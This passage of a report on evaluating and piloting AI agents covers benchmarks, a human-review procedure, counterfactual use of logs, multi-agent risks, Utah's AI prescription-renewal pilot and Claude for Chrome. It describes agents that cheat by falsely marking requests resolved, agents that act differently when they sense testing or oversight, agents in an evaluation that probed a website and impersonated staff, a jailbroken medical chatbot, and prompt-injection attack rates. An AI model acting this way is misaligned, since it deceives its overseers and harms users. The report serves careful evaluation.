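The tie at 65% may also be partly due to chance. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a few lucky results can change the average a lot. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so two models could tie even if one were better. The retailer can make a more precise comparison because it has thousands of closed refund cases to draw on.

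A model's rank also depends on which tasks a test contains. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on these tasks but reports that it is weak at software engineering. The order of two models can change even within one index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts the earlier GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. None of these scores covers refunds, so the retailer can use them to decide which models to try but not which one to trust with payments.

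### How much human review an agent needs

The retailer can let the agent settle some cases and send the rest to clerks. It then needs to know how often the agent and the clerks together get the right result, and how many cases the clerks have to read. *READY or Not*, by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, gives a four-step procedure for finding both.

1. Define success as a yes-or-no question for each case. For a refund, this could mean the right amount to the right account, with no breach of policy on the way.
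2. Run the agent on representative cases with known answers. On half of them, find the cheapest rule for human review that meets a target for reliability.
3. Freeze that rule.
4. Apply it to the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability, and not just the estimate, reaches the target.

The simplest kind of rule uses the agent's stated confidence. The organisation accepts every result above some level of confidence and has a person review the others. Reliability is then

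share accepted × success rate of accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers.

Suppose the refund agent is right in 92% of cases on its own, and clerks are right in 98% of the cases they review. The retailer sends clerks the 30% of cases in which the agent is least confident. If the agent's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, it might be right in 97% of the cases it handles alone, and overall reliability would be 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 97.3%. With an equally accurate agent whose confidence is no guide, the cases handled alone would still be only 92% right, and overall reliability would be 93.8%. To reach 97.3% with this second agent, the retailer would have to send 88% of cases to clerks, nearly three times as many.

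Scale AI's researchers tested the procedure on clinical audits. An agent reads a hospital patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes, no, or that the data are missing or medically ambiguous, and it states its confidence as a percentage. The researchers ran 16 agent systems on all 750 cases, using 375 to choose each system's rule and 375 to test it, with a target of 76% reliability. The table shows six of the systems. The accuracy figures come from the cases used to choose the rules, and all other figures come from the test cases.

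| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Lowest reviewer success rate at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Never qualifies |
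| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

The first two systems are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5. At 20,000 cases a month, people would have to read about 1,900 extra cases. The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the 16 systems, this ability had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of −0.12), so the retailer can't infer it from a benchmark score.

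GLM-5.2 failed even though it was among the most accurate systems when working alone. Its estimated reliability was just above the target, but the lower limit of the estimate was well below it, and so few cases went to review that even perfect reviewers could not have made up the difference. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only because every case went to a person, which amounts to not using the agent. Its stated confidence took only five values, and none gave a workable cut-off.

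The researchers expected some rules to look good on the first half by luck, so they required 81% there instead of 76%. Over a range of targets, 95% of the rules they chose with this margin passed on the second half, compared with 46% without it. If a rule fails, the retailer cannot adjust it and try again on the same cases, because those cases are no longer a fair test. The retailer should keep some cases back in case it needs a second attempt.

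The review percentages, 39.2% and 29.6%, are rough. Both systems in the main comparison ended up well above the 76% target, so neither figure is the smallest amount of review that would meet it. The figures also reflect the margin and the few cut-offs that each system's confidence levels allowed. For example, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 are equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence is the better guide, but Qwen needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable cut-off overshot the target by 11 points. The researchers report this case and recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

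A more serious limitation is that the study assumed reviewing clinicians would be right 90% of the time and did not measure their accuracy. If they were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. Reviewers may well do worse than usual here, since the rule sends them the cases that were hardest for the agent. The assumption also distorts the results for higher targets. At a target of 85%, the margin raised the requirement on the first half to 90%, the same as the reviewers' assumed success rate. The agents' accepted answers were less reliable than that, so every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review.

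All 750 cases came from existing patient records, so the study does not show how clinicians would work with these agents day to day. Scale AI also sells evaluation services and training data to companies that build and use AI, so it benefits if they come to see such testing as necessary. In the study's favour, the researchers chose the two systems for their main comparison before they looked at the second half of the results.

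The retailer could apply the procedure to its closed refund cases, but it would need a target far above 76%. It should measure its clerks' success rate, for instance by planting wrong proposals in their queue. If clerks are right in 98% of cases and the agent's accepted cases are no better, no review rule will reach 99%. The retailer also needs a separate limit for severe errors, because a success rate counts a refund that is $1 short the same as one sent to a thief. *READY or Not* allows for such a limit but doesn't use one in the clinical audits.

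### What existing logs show about a changed agent

In the clinical audits, the researchers could try many cut-offs on the same saved runs because each agent had finished before anyone decided whether to review its answer. But many changes affect the agent while it is still working. Suppose the retailer has logs of 600 cases in which the agent could pay up to $500 and now wants to lower the limit to $100. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much an organisation can learn about such a change from its existing logs. Their method follows each logged case to the first step where the change would have made a difference.

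Suppose that in 540 of the 600 cases the agent never tried to pay more than $100. The lower ceiling would have changed nothing in those cases, so their logged results still apply. The results of the other 60 depend on what happens when the agent reaches the ceiling. If the case goes straight to a clerk, the log covers everything up to that point, and the retailer only has to decide how to count a handover. The retailer might count it as an unfinished task with no further harm from the agent.

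If the agent instead gets a refusal and may try again, the retailer cannot tell from the old logs what it would do next, because they contain no refusals. The agent might ask a clerk for help, or it might pay $150 as two refunds of $75. Anywhere from none to all of the 60 cases could go wrong, a range of ten percentage points in the overall rate of harm. To narrow that range, the retailer can look for similar cases in the log, or it can rerun just those 60 cases by restoring the system to its state just before the refusal and running the agent from there.

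A new model raises the same problem. The retailer can give it the logged inputs and keep the old results for cases in which it takes the same action as the old model at every step. Long cases often fail this test. If the new model had an independent 98% chance of matching the old one at each step, it would match throughout a 40-step case only about 45% of the time.

#### Why the log must record when harm happened

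Suppose 12 of the 600 cases included a leaked address, and eight of those are among the 60 that the lower ceiling would have sent to a clerk. Under the new rule, leaks that came before the handover would still happen, but the agent would no longer cause those that came after it. If the log gives the step at which each leak occurred, the retailer can count how many would remain. For example, if three of the eight came before the handover, the new rule leaves seven leaks. If the log only marks each case as "leak" or "no leak", the number could be anywhere from four to 12. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range as a share of all cases.

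Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in experiments with agents that typed commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer system. When the log lacked the timing, the highest rate of harm they could not rule out was up to 2.5 times as high as when the log included it.

They also tested whether reruns could predict the results of live runs. They first tried to predict, from a log of 7,200 runs, the harm under two rules that would refuse some of the agent's actions but let it try again. The log alone was not enough to decide whether either rule was acceptable, so they reran only the cases that each rule would have interrupted, starting from saved states. The predicted rates of harm were within 1.5 percentage points of those in live runs, a margin they had registered in advance, and led to the same decision on each rule as the live runs did. The reruns took half as many calls to the agent as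 a live test would have needed. This saving is somewhat overstated, since it leaves out the calls used to produce the log and they worked out the size of the live test afterwards.

Predictions of this kind hold only if nothing else changes and the agent does not react to the change in advance. In a sandbox, researchers can meet the first condition fairly easily by restoring the files exactly. The retailer can restore its order database, but it cannot undo a customer's complaint to the bank. If a case depends on the customer's next message, a rerun needs a simulated customer, which brings back the uncertainty of simulation.

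The lesson for a pilot is to design the log before the first case. For every step, the retailer should record what the agent read, what it proposed, what happened and whether any harm had occurred by then. It should also save the state of its systems at points where a rule adopted later might intervene. Zhao and colleagues advise logging under the loosest rule that is still safe, since a log kept under a strict rule can't show what a looser one would allow. Shadow mode suits this well because the retailer can record proposed refunds of any size without paying them.

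### Risks that appear only with many agents

A pilot may run four agents, while the full rollout will run hundreds. If the agents never affect one another, the retailer can estimate total harm at rollout by multiplying the pilot's rate of harm by the larger number of cases, but this estimate may be badly wrong if the agents can see each other's work.

Cheating is one problem that could spread this way. Suppose a refund agent marks a difficult request as resolved without dealing with it, and gets credit for the case. Another agent that looks up the case may copy the shortcut, and its record then becomes an example for the rest. A clerk who notices can resolve the customer's request, but other agents may still copy the shortcut from the first agent's record unless someone removes it.

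Agents can also interfere with each other without copying anything. If they all pay refunds from one daily budget, a few large refunds in the morning may cause the other agents' refunds to be refused in the afternoon. An agent that had the budget to itself in the pilot would never have encountered such a refusal.

A small pilot could easily miss such effects. Suppose one agent in 200 starts to cheat without any example to follow. A pilot with four agents has a 2% chance of including at least one such agent. With 250 agents, the chance is 71%, and each cheat could then spread. The four-agent pilot would most likely show no cheating, however many refunds it handled, because its chance of including such an agent depends on how many agents it has.

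The size of the risk depends on what the agents share. If each refund agent works on its own requests and shares no memory with the others, it has no other agent to copy. In many systems, though, agents are less separate, and may read notes that other agents left on a customer's account or look up how another agent settled a similar case. Zhao and colleagues found a related problem in their sandbox, where tests that started from a clean workspace mispredicted what happened in live runs with a shared one. Their method instead starts reruns from a saved copy of whatever the agents share.

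The retailer can look for such effects in simulation, where running many agents puts no customer at risk. It could run as many agents as it plans to use, with the same shared notes, and plant one note in which an agent closes a request without resolving it and gets credit. A second run without the note would show how much cheating occurs anyway. The result applies to that arrangement of agents and could change if the retailer later lets them share more. During a canary release, the retailer can also check whether the rate of cheating per agent rises as it adds agents. The rate should stay roughly level if the agents are independent.

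### Agents that can tell a test from real work

The main objection to controlled tests is that an agent may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A customer called "Test User 4", a round order number or a payment tool that always responds instantly could reveal the test. If the agent is more careful as a result, a clean result is weak evidence of what it will do with real money.

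Zhao and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this concern. They list signs of oversight among the six features of agents that make the effects of a change hard to predict. When they told the agent about the new rule in its instructions, predictions from runs without that announcement no longer matched its behaviour. They conclude that results carry over only for the signs of oversight that were present in testing. The clinical audits and Epoch's tasks don't show how large the problem is in ordinary business use, because neither study had live deployment results for comparison.

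The finding matters when a pilot moves from supervision to full rollout. Suppose the refund agent's instructions say that a clerk will approve every payment. When the retailer removes the clerk, it will also remove that sentence, so the agent that goes live will have different instructions from the one in the pilot. It might check its work more carefully without a clerk, or less carefully if it had been careful only because of the clerk. The retailer can leave the sentence out from the start, or replay the same cases with and without it and compare the results.

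Test results may not carry over to the real job if the agent recognizes the test, or if the test lacks something the job provides. In the simulated offices of *Read and Ignore*, for example, agents had nobody to ask for instructions. To check for such effects, the retailer can take last week's cases from shadow mode and rerun them in the test environment with the same model. Because the requests are identical, any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the environment. If the agent got 5% of the cases wrong in shadow mode and 2% in the test, the test is too easy or the agent behaves differently in it.

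This comparison works for common errors but not for rare ones. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 cases, and only when it judges the situation to be real, would probably look the same in both settings. Shadow mode may not trigger that behaviour either if the agent can see that its payments never go through.

The objection also applies more to clean records than to failures if agents tend to behave better when they suspect a test. A failure would still be a good reason to worry. But an agent might also behave worse in a test, taking risks it would avoid with an actual customer because it believes nothing around it is real. The retailer should therefore read the trajectories of failed tests to see whether the agent treated the case as an exercise, although the agent may not mention this in its reasoning.

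Connecting the agent to real systems makes a test more realistic, but it can be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises three incidents from October 2026, in which agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch had no part in running the evaluation. The agents did not reach any private data. For the refund agent, a realistic copy of the payment system is a safer way to hide the signs of a test than a live connection to the bank.

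## What real pilots have reported

Since January 2026, an AI agent in Utah has been handling patients' requests to renew prescriptions. State officials have published the contract, some early results and their dispute with the doctors who advise them, so outsiders can examine this pilot unusually closely.

### How the Utah pilot works

The agent comes from Doctronic, a company that already ran a free medical chatbot. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product the law would otherwise block. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would take no enforcement action over the agent's renewals, as long as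 Doctronic kept to the terms.

A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent reads the photograph and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician.
3. The agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
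4. The agent either approves the renewal for the pharmacy or escalates the case.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The agent may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs on an approved list of about 190. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems less strict than its wording suggests, since the list in the agreement includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and the same memo names kidney and thyroid tests among the results that could inform a renewal.

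The agreement divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
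| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

Phase 1 is supervised. Risk increases most with the move to Phase 2, when a patient may already have taken the pills by the time a physician looks at the case. Phase 3 is close to full rollout for the drugs on the list.

The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but gives no number for any of them, so a 91% agreement rate neither passes nor fails. The state can stop the pilot by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it has no stop condition specifying when officials should do so.

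### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

Accounts of the first threshold differ. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and a state spokesperson gave MedPage Today (2026) a similar description. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, puts it at 250 patients.

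Mello's reading matches the contract, which states the threshold twice, both times as the first 250 patients, without mentioning drug classes. As signed, the contract requires prior review for 250 patients in total. Officials may have adopted a stricter rule later, since the office's director can amend the protocol in writing.

For the riskier drugs, it matters whether the 250-case threshold applies to each drug class or to all classes combined. The approved list has at least nine classes, so a threshold for each class would require reviewing at least 2,250 prescriptions. With 250 patients overall, some classes might contribute very few. If ten of them took blood thinners and the agent made no severe errors with them, the upper limit on its severe error rate for that class would still be about 26%, compared with 1.2% after 250 cases without a severe error.

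Phase 2 has a similar discrepancy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of a 10% sample of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase and leaves sampling to Phase 3. If each of the 1,000 patients made one request, the sample would contain about 100 cases. Finding no errors in that sample would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, compared with 0.3% if physicians reviewed all 1,000 cases and found none.

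### The first five months

In May, Utah released results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory work. Physicians reviewed both groups. The table converts the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* into cases per 1,000 requests.

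| The agent's decision | The physician's view | Share of that group | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal was appropriate | 91% | 655 |
| Renew | More information was necessary | 9% | 65 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 69% | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 31% | 87 |

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Since the pilot was still in Phase 1, the number was probably a few hundred at most. It could have been higher, because patients can request several renewals and officials could keep the pilot in Phase 1 beyond 250 patients.

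Without the count, we can't tell how precise the percentages are. If the agent had recommended 100 renewals, a 91% agreement rate would be consistent with a true rate between about 84% and 95%. With 500 recommendations, the range would be about 88% to 93%. Both ranges assume that the cases are independent, but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the agent misunderstands such a patient's medical history, it may repeat the mistake in each renewal.

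The agent and the physicians agreed in about 85% of cases, counting an "overly cautious" escalation as a case the physician would have renewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then about 0.61, just inside the range conventionally called substantial. The physicians were reviewing the agent's decisions instead of making their own, so agreement was probably higher than it would be between two independent assessors.

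The agent's disagreements with physicians leaned towards caution. Per 1,000 requests, there were 87 unnecessary escalations and 65 disputed renewals. The state's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to see it reduced.

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would make the agent more useful, but the 91% applies to the agent before tuning. After tuning, the agent would approve some cases that it now escalates, and these are likely to be harder than the ones it already approves. Doctronic would therefore need new Phase 1 results for the tuned version.

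### Why the state reports both 91% and 97%

The state also reported an agreement rate of 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate, given the information the agent had collected. The first physician approved 91% of the same renewals. In the other 9%, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case.

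The first physician questioned about 65 of every 1,000 renewal requests. The second physician approved about 43 of those, leaving about 22 that neither approved. In Phase 2, those 22 prescriptions would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them. They were not necessarily harmful, since the physician may only have wanted to see a recent blood test.

The 97% figure is biased upward because only renewals that the first physician disputed got a second review. Any renewal the first physician approved counted as appropriate, even if a colleague would have questioned it. A second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate.

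Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between the two figures to normal disagreement among reviewers, but that can't fully explain it. If the first physicians' doubts had been random, the second physicians would have approved about 91% of the disputed renewals, the same share as for renewals in general, and the combined figure would have been above 99%. They actually approved about two thirds, so there was probably a real reason to doubt some of the disputed renewals.

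*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides by the State of Utah for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. The second reviews of disputed cases cannot establish this. To test it, a second physician would have to review a random sample that included approved renewals, without knowing the first physician's decisions.

### What the reviewing physicians could not see

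The reviewing physicians belonged to Doctronic's own network, and the company had a strong interest in the result, though the physicians may have been conscientious. They also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient had recently developed kidney disease and did not mention it, the agent could approve the renewal, the physician could see nothing wrong in the file and approve it too, and the case would count as agreement.

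The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memo lists information that a full health record might contain but a record of dispensed drugs does not, such as laboratory results, new diagnoses, a bad reaction to a single dose, and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The agreement rate measures how well the agent reasons from the facts it has, but not how often it lacks an important one. A refund clerk who saw only the agent's summary of a customer's email could also be missing an important fact.

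The state has started an independent review, which its slides describe as validation of the reported data. The reviewer could check whether Doctronic counted correctly and whether its physicians were too lenient. To find missing facts, the reviewer would also need full health records for a sample of patients.

The reported results also lack a comparison with ordinary renewals. The office points out in its memo that busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can also give some emergency refills based only on what a patient has received before. If ordinary renewals get so little review, the agent might be at least as careful as the usual process. The state could test this by having independent physicians judge a mixture of the agent's and physicians' renewals without knowing which are which.

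Doctronic's application also relied on an earlier study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The leading diagnosis from Doctronic's AI system matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of the company's co-founders were among the study's authors. The study is weak evidence about prescription renewals because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a safe renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription.

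### Serious harm and deliberate misuse

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had also used a published medical risk scale to analyse the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the agent, and none rated higher than "minor-to-moderate".

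This is reassuring about the pilot as the state was running it, with a physician approving every prescription, but it is much weaker evidence about the agent alone. Even if physicians had found no severe errors in the agent's original decisions for 250 patients, the upper limit on its severe error rate would be 1.2%, or 12 patients in every 1,000. After another 1,000 patients with no severe errors in Phase 2, the limit would fall to 0.24%.

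Harm from a renewal can also be slow to appear and hard to trace. A retailer will usually hear from a customer whose refund never arrived, but a patient who stays on the wrong dose for six months may never learn that the renewal was a mistake. The medical licensing board was worried about this kind of case. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but the agreement does not require it to contact every patient months later to check for harm.

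The office also received an outside security report that found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed blocks prevented the agent from dispensing controlled drugs. That conclusion does not cover what a determined attacker could do with the drugs on the approved list.

*Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that other researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a dose of pain medication and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. The researchers said that flaws remained after they alerted the company. Utah's renewal system has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks, so the pilot may not make the same mistakes. The results still show the value of a fixed list of permitted drugs, which works even if someone has persuaded the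 agent to recommend something dangerous.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, urged the state in a letter to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They did not report that the agent had harmed anyone.

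State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They said Phase 2 would start only after Phase 1 had shown consistent safety, and that the AI office had the authority to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the results with them.

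The officials addressed the immediate danger well. While a physician checks each prescription first, the pilot resembles a clinic where an assistant prepares renewals for the doctor to sign. The officials were much less convincing about the next phase. They did not define "consistent safety", and the agreement has no values for the benchmarks, so the board could not know what result would lead the state to stop, or to let the agent send prescriptions without prior approval.

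Publishing an error rate would have helped, but it would not have ended the dispute, because the board also believed that physicians should review such proposals before anyone tries them on patients. Who has that authority is not a question an error rate can answer. By the time of Fierce Healthcare's article, the state's AI office had set up a joint working group with the board. It could have done so before the launch, when the board's advice on drugs and thresholds would have been easiest to use.

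Other doctors' criticisms concerned the longer term. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the approach a flawed regulatory playbook and wanted AI systems to meet common standards before they practise medicine, as doctors must. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs after the pilot, possibly including some injectables for diabetes.

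### Changes during the pilot

The office proposed several changes in its May memo. The most contested was whether the agent should need a patient's full health record before renewing anything. The office considered three options:

- Require the record, or a free video visit with a clinician if the record is unavailable.
- Recommend the record or a visit, and write down the reason if the patient declines.
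- Leave the pilot as it was.

It chose the second option. By one estimate in the memo, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people who most need an easier way to renew a prescription. Patients' reasons for declining would also be useful data.

However, part of the office's reasoning holds only for Phase 1. The office argued that requiring the record would add little safety, partly because a physician already reviewed every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. That review ends when Phase 2 begins, which is also when the missing information becomes more dangerous. The office also argued that the approved list already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most, but this is hard to reconcile with its next proposals, several of which require laboratory results for drugs on the list.

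Those proposals followed comments from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs. For two anticoagulants and an antiplatelet drug, the agent would ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and escalate the case if the patient answered yes to any question. These patients would first get a 30-day supply and have to see a physician after about 90 days. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

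This is a sensible way to handle rare but serious harms. A few hundred cases are too few to show that the agent causes dangerous bleeding in fewer than 1 patient in 10,000. The state can limit that risk by changing which renewals the agent may approve, much as the retailer can cap refunds.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and renewals in the pilot exempted from the cap. Without these changes, injured patients might have carried much of the residual risk.

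In its slides for the board, the state lists one removed drug, updated liability terms and better access to health records among the improvements to the pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (July 2026) refers to several removed drugs. Both accounts may be right, because the office had dropped several drugs on expert advice before the launch. The article also reports that the chair of the medical board was worried about blood thinners.

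### Where Utah stood at the end of 2026

Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in Phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare. The wider programme was growing faster. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covered pilots by four companies (Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI) and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had decided to sign on. The state was also considering about 40 more proposals, according to its slides for the board.

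Legion's pilot, which also renews prescriptions, begins with physicians reviewing the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Requests are a third unit of counting, after patients and prescriptions per drug class. If some patients make several requests, the 250 requests will cover fewer than 250 people, and the two pilots' first phases will not be directly comparable.

Doctronic's original 12-month pilot ended on October 24, 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months. Without an extension, Doctronic had to give the state a final report within 30 days, covering any harm to patients, complaints and lawsuits.

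The five-month results came entirely from renewals that a physician checked first. They give the state some reason to continue Phase 1 and to let other companies start their own supervised pilots. They provide little evidence about what happens when the agent sends a prescription and a physician reviews it later. The state also does not have strong evidence of benefits yet. In its three-month update, the office mentioned favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support for several languages, but it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

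### A browser agent that started with 1,000 users

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan access to Claude for Chrome, an agent that reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms in a user's browser. The main risk was prompt injection. A browser agent is particularly exposed to it because it reads pages that anyone may have written.

Anthropic measured the risk before the release by attacking its own agent in 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Against a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. The agent also asked for permission before actions such as making a purchase, and Anthropic blocked it from some types of websites, including financial services.

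The risk to a user depends partly on how often the agent encounters an attack, which a staged test does not measure. An 11.2% success rate would be alarming if every web page contained one. Anthropic limited the first release to 1,000 people, which reduced the number it could harm while it learned what real users and pages were like. GovTech took a similar approach with its coding agents, starting with its own employees and low-risk systems.

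Anthropic opened the agent to all subscribers on the same plan in November 2025 and to its other paid plans in December. By then it had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and reported that an attacker who kept adapting succeeded about 1% of the time. It still considered this a meaningful risk. Both the model and the test had changed, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% isn't a clean measure of improvement. Anthropic had not announced how low the attack success rate had to be before it would give more people access.

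### A bank that reversed its job cuts

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse a decision it had based on an AI system's early results. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to handle incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising and managers were offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

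The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors and still needed the 45 roles. Reversing the job cuts is different from withdrawing the bot. This was also a rollout rather than a pilot, and a voice bot may do much less than an agent.

The case is still useful for the retailer because the problem was what the bank inferred from the bot's performance. A bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while total calls rise by 3,000, leaving staff with more work. The retailer should count the refund cases that still reach its clerks, including customers who come back because the agent did not solve their problem. It should also wait until those numbers have held for some time before it dismisses anyone.

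### Which pilots people hear about

These three cases differ in who measured the results and in what they counted.

| Case | Who measured | Numerical criteria published beforehand | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | Doctronic's physicians, with an independent review under way | No | Disputed decisions, complaints and reported harm |
| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | No | Successful attacks in staged tests |
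| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | The bank, with the union disputing its account | No | The public argument was about call volumes, not the bot's errors |

If an organisation sets no criteria in advance, it can decide after seeing the results that they are good enough. It may do so in good faith, because it is easy to find reasons to accept 91% when there is no other number to compare it with.

Published pilots are also a selected group. A company has good reasons to publicise a successful pilot, especially if it sells the agent, and few reasons to describe one that it stopped. Suppose 20 retailers each test the same refund agent on 100 cases, and its true error rate is 5%. If each retailer publishes its results only when it finds two errors or fewer, two or three of the 20 will probably publish. Their reports will show an average error rate of about 1.6%, even though each report is accurate.

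Failures can become public when someone outside the organisation has the power to expose them. The bank's staff had a union that could challenge the bank's figures. Before the launch in Utah, Doctronic agreed to report monthly on refusals, complaints and disagreements with physicians, whether or not the results were favourable. The public can request some of those records, but the reported results do not include the number of cases.

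A retailer reading a supplier's success story should ask how many other customers piloted the same agent and how many of them still use it.

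## How pilot results become a decision

After 600 cases, the retailer has to expand, extend, narrow or stop its pilot. That choice is easier to defend if the retailer decided beforehand which results would lead to each option. Utah's prescription pilot had three phases but no required results for moving between them.

Most published advice on such decisions consists of proposals. Huo and colleagues end their paper on testing agents with a readiness checklist, but report no trial of it. *The Integrator Advantage* sorts possible uses of agents into four groups, but is conceptual and includes no field study. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, sets out a full process for authorising an agent. The report draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, but it recommends this process rather than documenting what their organisations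 do.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing practice. It examines 22 systems that use language models to help engineers run online services. Fourteen only give advice, six investigate problems without changing anything, and two can make changes within tight limits. Neither of those two has been tested in a controlled comparison in live operation. The survey's advice on when to give an agent more authority is also a proposal.

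### Criteria with numbers in them

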